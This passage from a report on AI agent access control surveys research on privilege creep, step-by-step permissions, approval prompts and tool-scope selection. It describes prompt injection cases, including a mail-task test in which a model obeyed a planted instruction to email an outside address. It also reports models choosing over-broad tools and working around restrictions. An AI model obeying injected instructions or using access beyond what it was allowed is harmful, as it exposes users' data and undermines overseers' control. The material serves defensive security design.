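| Agent accounts with a required sponsor | Available from Microsoft |
| Permissions that end unless someone renews them | Available from Microsoft |
| Periodic reviews by sponsors or owners | Available, but manual in May 2026 |
| Reconfirmation policies and disabling of inactive agents | Microsoft preview |
| A common format for agent accounts in SCIM | Experimental draft in October 2025 |
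| NIST guide with an example system | Proposed |

Microsoft's documentation is good evidence of what the product offers, but not of how well companies use it. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many sponsors read the reminders and how often they let access end. The product also can't manage agents that aren't on the company's list. If an employee gives their own password to an outside agent, that agent may never appear there, much like Nadia's website hosting account.

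### Evidence from ordinary software accounts

Organizations have given accounts to ordinary software for much longer than to AI agents, so software accounts offer a rough guide to what may go wrong with agents. *Permissions on the Loose* examined small cloud applications whose code was public. It used the actions in each program's code to work out which permissions the program needed, then compared those with the permissions its developers had granted.

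The median application had nine permissions and needed one, a much smaller excess than the totals given earlier for all 789 applications suggest (538,390 held and 1,896 needed). Most of the excess came from 184 applications whose developers had used wildcards, which grant every action that matches a pattern, such as all actions in a storage service. Based on the averages in *Permissions on the Loose*, those 184 held about 529,500 permissions, or 98% of the total.

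Wildcards are convenient because the developer doesn't have to find out which actions the program uses. They can also give the program excess access later, even if no one changes its permissions. If the cloud provider adds a new action to the storage service, every program with a wildcard for that service can use it.

Sharing permissions also gave programs more access than they needed. In 699 of the applications, the developers had written a single set of permissions for all the functions, the separate small programs that make up an application. One application for managing tasks had five functions, all with the same six permissions. Each function needed only one, but the function that displayed the list of tasks could also delete tasks. A company that runs five agents under one account would have the same problem.

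When the researchers tested the reduced permissions, one function broke because their tool had missed something the function needed. But the study shows how much excess access developers grant even when a program's needs are fixed and can be found in its code. An AI agent's needs are harder to determine because the model chooses many of its actions while it works. Reading the claims agent's code might show which tools it can use, but not which ones the next claim will require.

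*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracked about 31,000 non-human accounts at one organization on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, using roughly 100 snapshots of their permissions taken over about a year. The study measured access that was too broad from the first day, so it can't show whether such accounts gain permissions over time.

Some accounts moved repeatedly through the same sets of permissions. Suppose an account can only read data on Monday, has full control on Tuesday, can make limited changes on Wednesday, and can only read again on Thursday. Parisel calls such a cycle a "ratchet" if at least one change is never directly reversed. This example qualifies because the account goes directly from read-only access to full control but never directly back.

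An account in such a cycle eventually returns to the permissions it started with, so the pattern differs from privilege creep, even though its name suggests permissions that only grow. In the largest group with changing permissions, the pattern appeared repeatedly in 132 of about 1,200 accounts, or 11%. Permissions did not vary in 88.7% of groups.

A reviewer who sees the example account on Monday or Thursday would think it can only read data. Parisel argues that the account's risk should reflect the highest level of access it has during the cycle. That seems right for an account that regularly regains full control, since a thief with its password can wait until it does. But Parisel studied one organization and did not test whether these accounts were involved in any security incidents.

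A breach that Microsoft disclosed in 2024 shows how a forgotten software account can give an attacker access to more important systems. According to Bistolfi and colleagues, the attacker first got into an old account in a test environment. That account could control an application with much broader permissions. The attacker used the application to create malicious applications and read corporate mailboxes.

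Bistolfi and colleagues call this a textbook case of privilege creep and say the test account had gathered elevated privileges over time. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the account as low-privilege and attribute the elevated permissions to the application. If the second description is right, a reviewer who checked only the account's own permissions could have found little wrong. The reviewer would also have needed to check which applications the account could control and what those applications could do.

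If the claims agent can change the settings of a payment program, it has more access than its 12 permissions show. A named owner and an end date for the old test environment might have prevented the breach, but only if the owner had known about the application's connection to the corporate systems.

### Copies and changing tasks

The staff procedure assumes that each account belongs to one person whose job changes every few years. If a storm brings in thousands of claims, the insurer might start 200 copies of the claims agent, all with the same 12 permissions. Reviewing each copy separately would be as repetitive as reviewing every employee in the same role.

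Entra handles this with blueprints, which are templates for creating agents. According to Microsoft, every agent inherits its blueprint's settings, and disabling a blueprint shuts down all its agents at once. Leila could review the blueprint once and then check whether the company still needs 200 copies. A mistake in the blueprint would affect all 200, so the blueprint deserves a more careful review than one person's account.

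Shutting down every copy could also stop the whole claims department. An administrator can instead disable one copy's identity, but only if each copy has its own. In Foundry, Microsoft's system for building agents, agents in the same project share one identity until someone publishes them. If ten agents share an identity, that identity must have every permission any of them needs, and disabling it stops all ten.

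Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose Tom's assistant has six permissions and starts a second agent to look up a policy number, a task that needs only one of them. The second agent should receive only that one. South warns that there is no clear mechanism for reducing permissions at each step, so the second agent might receive all six. If it then starts a third agent, Tom may not know that the third agent exists or what it can do in his name.

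An agent's task can change within minutes. Suppose the claims agent eventually has 30 permissions, and each claim requires three of them. Over a month it uses all 30, so neither a review nor a search for unused permissions would find anything to remove. But during any one claim, it has 27 permissions it doesn't need. A person doing several kinds of work also has excess permissions at any given moment, but a misled or faulty agent can use them much faster. An end date six months away doesn't reduce the excess during each claim, so some systems end each permission when the step that needs it is done.

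### Approving an agent's requests

A company can have the agent ask a person before certain actions instead of granting all permissions in advance. Coding agents, for example, may ask before they run a command or change a file. The person can judge the request in context, which a manager approving access six months earlier could not.

South expects people to face thousands of approval requests as agents multiply, and warns of "reflexive approval", which resembles the approval bias in staff access reviews. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to consider, the user spends 33 minutes answering them. Many users will start clicking "approve" without reading, or give the agent broad permission so that it stops asking.

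As with a low revocation rate in staff reviews, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A user who should refuse only ten of 1,000 requests would approve 99% even with perfect judgement. To find out whether staff read the requests, a company could occasionally insert a harmless test request that they should refuse and count how many people approve it.

During a long task, the user may have gone home by the time the agent needs an answer. South describes a method called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, which sends the agent's request to the user's phone. The request can include what the agent wants to do and its reasons. The agent can continue with other parts of the task until the user replies.

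The message in a request gives useful context, but the agent may have written it. If a document the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection, the agent might describe a harmful action as routine. A safer request would also show facts taken directly from the system, such as a payment's amount and the receiving account.

People would probably consider each prompt more carefully if there were fewer. The insurer could let the agent look up policies without asking, require approval for payments over $1,000, and block it from changing bank details. As South recognizes, this is less precise, because rules set in advance for a flexible agent usually allow more than a particular task needs. The insurer has to choose between excess permissions and more interruptions, and for actions it can easily undo, excess permissions are often the smaller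 problem.

### Access that nobody granted

The staff procedure covers only permissions that someone has granted. It assumes that people can't or won't do what their accounts don't permit. That is sometimes false for people, as with the employees who shared passwords, and it can be false for agents too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had worked around restrictions.

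An access review would not reveal this, because Leila could correctly confirm all 12 of the claims agent's permissions while the agent did something that none of them was meant to allow. An end date would not help until it arrived. The company also needs limits that don't depend on the agent following instructions, and someone has to examine what the agent did.

South recommends placing a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it uses. For each request, the checkpoint identifies the agent and the user it is working for, then queries a separate service to determine whether the action is allowed. The company's security team controls the rules, so the developer doesn't have to build them into every agent.

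A checkpoint can only stop requests that pass through it. Some agents operate a web browser or a computer screen as a person would, and South warns that this bypasses controls designed for direct connections between programs. The insurer should therefore use the claims agent's own account to try to open records and websites the agent shouldn't be able to reach, the kind of test Morgan Stanley failed to run on its portals. If any of them open, Leila should disable the agent until someone has closed the gap, even if every permission on its list is correct.

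## Ending an agent's permission when the step that needs it is done

Software can grant and remove a permission in the middle of a task, so an agent's access can end much sooner than an employee's. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the effect of removing permissions mid-task. It uses "privilege creep" for a permission that an agent can still use after the last step that needed it. This kind of creep builds up over minutes instead of years.

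### Four ways to time access

They compared four arrangements:

- Full access: the agent has every permission in its field, such as everything a mail system allows, for the whole task.
- Whole-task access: the agent receives all the permissions the task will need at the start and keeps them.
- Add and keep: the agent starts with nothing, receives each permission when it first needs it, and keeps it.
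- Step-by-step access: the agent has only the permission that the current step needs and loses it when the step ends.

An agent might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with each step needing a different permission. One way to measure its unnecessary access is to count the permissions it could use but doesn't need at each step, then add up the counts. One unnecessary permission during one step is one permission-step.

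| Arrangement | Unnecessary while reading | While changing the setting | While sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task access | Change, send | Read, send | Read, change | 6 |
| Add and keep | None | Read | Read, change | 3 |
| Step-by-step access | None | None | None | 0 |

Under whole-task access, three of the six permission-steps come from permissions the agent received before it needed them, and three come from permissions it kept after it had finished with them. Adding permissions on request removes the first three but not the other three, so at the last step the agent can still read the file and change the setting, as it could under whole-task access.

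The gap widens quickly in longer tasks. If a task has *n* steps and each needs a different permission, whole-task access produces *n*(*n* − 1) unnecessary permission-steps, and add and keep produces half as many. For a 20-step task, the totals are 380 and 190.

### Replaying 12 workflows

Yu and colleagues wrote 12 workflows of four to seven steps, covering storage, communication and cloud operations. A program replayed the steps under each arrangement, with no AI model choosing the actions. These are the average permission-steps per workflow:

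| Arrangement | Not needed yet | Left over | Never needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| Whole-task access | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Add and keep | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Step-by-step access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that replaced full access with whole-task access would cut the total by 78% without reducing leftover access. If it looked only at the total, it could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had fixed privilege creep.

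The replay's results follow from its design, so they are not evidence about how real agents behave. For workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, *n*(*n* − 1) is 12, 20, 30 and 42, which averages 26. Step-by-step access scores zero by definition. The 91.33 figure depends on how many spare permissions the researchers put in each field.

When the workflows finished, the agent still had an average of 22.33 permissions under "full access" and 5.5 under both "whole-task access" and "add and keep". Removing all permissions at the end of the task would clear these, but it would not reduce the leftover access during the task.

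### A planted instruction in a mail task

The researchers also let a model choose the actions in one simulated mail task. Qwen2 7B, a small model released in 2024, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, the delivery receipt contained a planted instruction to send another message to an outside address.

The model tried to obey all 12 times. The extra message went out in all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, and in none of the three with step-by-step access. After the refusal, the model still archived the original message. It completed the required steps in all 24 runs.

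The result of nine out of nine against none out of three is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each arrangement had three runs with the planted instruction, and the model took the same actions in all three, so the test amounts to one observation per arrangement. The step-by-step runs took about 42 seconds, compared with 30 for whole-task access and add and keep, but the researchers didn't randomize the order of the runs, so the difference doesn't show that step-by-step access slows an agent down.

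The planted instruction also happened to arrive just after the agent had lost permission to send. If it had been in the original message, the agent could have written to the outside address during the sending step, because the simulator's permissions allowed an action, such as sending mail, without limiting the recipient. A safer permission would allow only one message to one address.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers supplied the correct permission for every step. A real system has to work out which permission each step needs and will sometimes be wrong. Their workflows also never branched, retried a failed action or needed the same permission twice, all of which are common in real work. An agent that needs to reread a file after editing it will get stuck unless it can regain permission to read it.

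### Deciding when a step is over

A real system also needs a reliable sign that a step has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system built for coding agents. Each task has a contract, written in advance, that lists the files the agent starts with, any others it may request, and the events that end each extra permission.

In one example, the agent has to add a time limit to two parts of a program. It starts with access to the first part and asks for access to the file containing the second. PORTICO grants the request because the contract allows it, and removes the permission when the tests pass. The agent cannot extend its access by claiming it still has work to do, because PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test PORTICO started itself or a person's approval.

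Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never removed a permission. In ten runs, both systems completed the task. When the agent later tried to read the extra file again, PORTICO refused all ten times and the other system allowed it all ten times.

Removing permissions also made some tasks fail. In extra runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed in place. The failures occurred when a contract ended a permission too early, offered no way to restore it, or relied on the agent to request it again and the agent didn't. In the main test on real projects, however, all 14 tasks succeeded under both systems.

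On a larger set of invented coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. Some of those failures had other causes, such as permissions that were too narrow from the start. But agents succeeded only 21% of the time when every request for extra access was refused.

### Choosing the right permissions

Ending a permission on time does little good if the agent should never have had it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is about how to choose the smallest set of permissions for an agent's plan. This is hard because online services group actions into bundles that overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 actions appear in more than one bundle.

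Suppose a plan needs to read an event and list the guests. One bundle allows reading plus one other action, a second allows listing plus one other action, and a third allows both needed actions plus one more. Choosing the narrowest bundle for each action would allow four actions in total, while the third bundle allows only three. MiniScope calculates which combination covers the plan with the fewest allowed actions.

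The researchers tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to the time a task took. When the researchers asked language models to choose the permissions instead, three leading commercial models of 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models matched it 20–34% of the time.

They also found six overly broad connections between AI assistants and outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, requested permissions covering 50 actions when 32 would have been enough. The extra actions included changing and deleting e-mails, although the connection offered only reading.

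There may not always be a single best combination of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether there is only one. Counting the actions a combination allows gives deleting a mailbox the same weight as reading a label, so a company might reasonably prefer a combination that allows more actions but would do less damage if misused.

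MiniScope asks the user to approve new permissions once, for the current session, or always. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of the requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped being asked because the agent kept every permission it had ever needed, as in the add and keep arrangement.

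#### Letting the rules change during a task

MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan, so if a planted instruction adds a harmful action to the plan, the user has to notice and refuse it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on permission changes. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Separate software checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones didn't. If they would, someone has to approve them; otherwise they take effect automatically.

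Only 6% of the changes needed approval in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another test set. Agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. Every expansion in these tests was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

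Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from Progent's first set of rules, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later changes. Whole-task access didn't stop the planted instruction in the mail test, but Progent's rules can also limit details such as the recipient. An attacker who wants the agent to write to an outside address gains little from a leftover permission to message only Alice.

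Progent doesn't necessarily remove permissions after use. In the researchers' example, an agent finds an e-mail, looks up a Slack username, reads recent messages and sends a summary. When the agent is ready to send the summary, its rules still allow the e-mail search and the username lookup, which it no longer needs. Both permissions are narrow and fairly harmless.

#### Granting too much or too little

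A model that chooses an agent's permissions can grant access the task doesn't need, withhold access the task needs, or do both. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 tasks in which a model must decide which files a coding agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and programs check whether the agent can do the task with those permissions and whether an attack succeeds. A more cautious model grants less unnecessary access but is more likely to withhold access a task needs.

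Noyan (2026) measured this trade-off in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, training a small language model to read descriptions of office tasks and choose from 15 permissions, then testing it on 100 new tasks. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the access they would otherwise have had, with riskier permissions counting for more. Also limiting them to the permissions the model chose for each task raised this to 84.4%.

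However, 21% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set in advance for real use. The 84.4% figure also includes those mistaken removals as reductions in risk. Noyan argues that choosing access for each task is practical for agents, though it never was for staff, because agents receive their tasks as text that software can read. That seems right, but most companies would still have a serious problem if a fifth of tasks failed or needed help.

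An agent that delegates work also has to choose its helpers' permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to do this. In one example, a helper had to examine satellite images. The untrained model gave it a whole folder and three tools, while the trained one gave it two images, an information file and one tool. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task and the untrained one completed four, so the narrower access didn't hinder the work in this small example.

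### When agents choose a broader tool than they need

An agent with several suitable tools may use the most powerful one. To check someone's calendar, for instance, it could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that can open everything in the person's workspace. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks with six tools, three narrow and three broad, any of which could do the job.

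Six of the models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of the tasks. The worst was Qwen3-8B, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. When the researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, many models switched to a broad tool. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

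Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less after repeated failures. Special training brought Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of broad tools down to 27%, with little effect on its general ability. Training models to refuse harmful requests was not a reliable substitute, because it reduced unnecessary use slightly in one model and increased it in another.

When a company grants access one step at a time, an agent with permission only for the calendar tool can't switch to the broader workspace tool by itself. It may still request access to the workspace tool if the calendar tool fails to connect, so the company should retry the calendar tool before granting the request.

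### An agent that serves a team for nine months

Suppose an agent works for the eight people in Tom's complaints department from January to September. It handles about 20 complaints a day and prepares a report every quarter. Priya, the head of the department, is its owner. The agent uses 11 types of permission, which should end at different times:

| When access ends | Permissions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
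| After the step | Read a medical report, send a letter, pay a refund, submit the quarterly report | The agent usually needs them once, and misuse is hard to undo |
| After the task | Read a complaint's file, read the customer's policy, add notes to the file, read the quarter's closed complaints | The agent returns to them between steps |
| When Priya decides at a review | See the list of new complaints, read the standard letters, request other permissions | The agent needs them whatever it is working on |

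Tom asks the agent to help a customer whose $80 refund never arrived. The agent gets access to that complaint's file and that customer's policy, and finds that the original payment failed. Tom approves a new payment. The agent can now make one payment of $80 to that customer, and the permission ends when the payment system confirms the payment. If the system doesn't respond, someone should check whether the money went out before giving the agent permission to pay again.

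If the agent pays 20 refunds a day and has permission to pay only for the 30 seconds each one takes, it can pay money for 10 minutes a day. Its access to files can't be shortened as much, because it needs them for the whole complaint. If the agent waits nine days for the customer to reply, the company could suspend that access and restore it when the reply arrives.

The agent can also accumulate file access without any change to its list of permission types. If it kept access to every file it opened, after 190 working days it could open 3,800 files, but a summary might still show one permission called "read complaint file". Priya should therefore check that the agent can no longer open old files, not just count the permission types.

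Ending access to a medical report doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Santos-Grueiro notes that PORTICO removes the ability to act on a file but not the model's memory of it. If the complaints agent keeps notes between tasks, the company also needs a rule for deleting medical details from them.

Asking a person to approve every step would encourage them to approve without thinking, since twenty complaints a day, each with one letter and one refund, would mean 40 requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic finding that users accepted about 93% of manual permission prompts. The company could automatically allow letters to a customer's recorded address and ask Tom only about refunds.

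Those automatic approvals depend on lasting rules, which can accumulate too. In March, after a storm causes a backlog, Priya adds a rule that lets the agent request permission to reopen closed complaints. The backlog project ends in May, but nobody deletes the rule. In September the agent doesn't have the permission, so a list of its current access looks correct. But the agent can still get the permission within seconds, and if approval is automatic, the old rule is almost as risky as permanent access.

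Priya's periodic review should therefore cover the three lasting permissions and the rules for requesting all the others. Including the forgotten rule, she has 12 decisions to make, instead of thousands of individual grants to check. She should give temporary rules an end date, as with temporary staff access, and record what each one is for. She shouldn't delete a rule just because it is idle, since the agent will again need the rule for submitting the quarterly report at the end of September.
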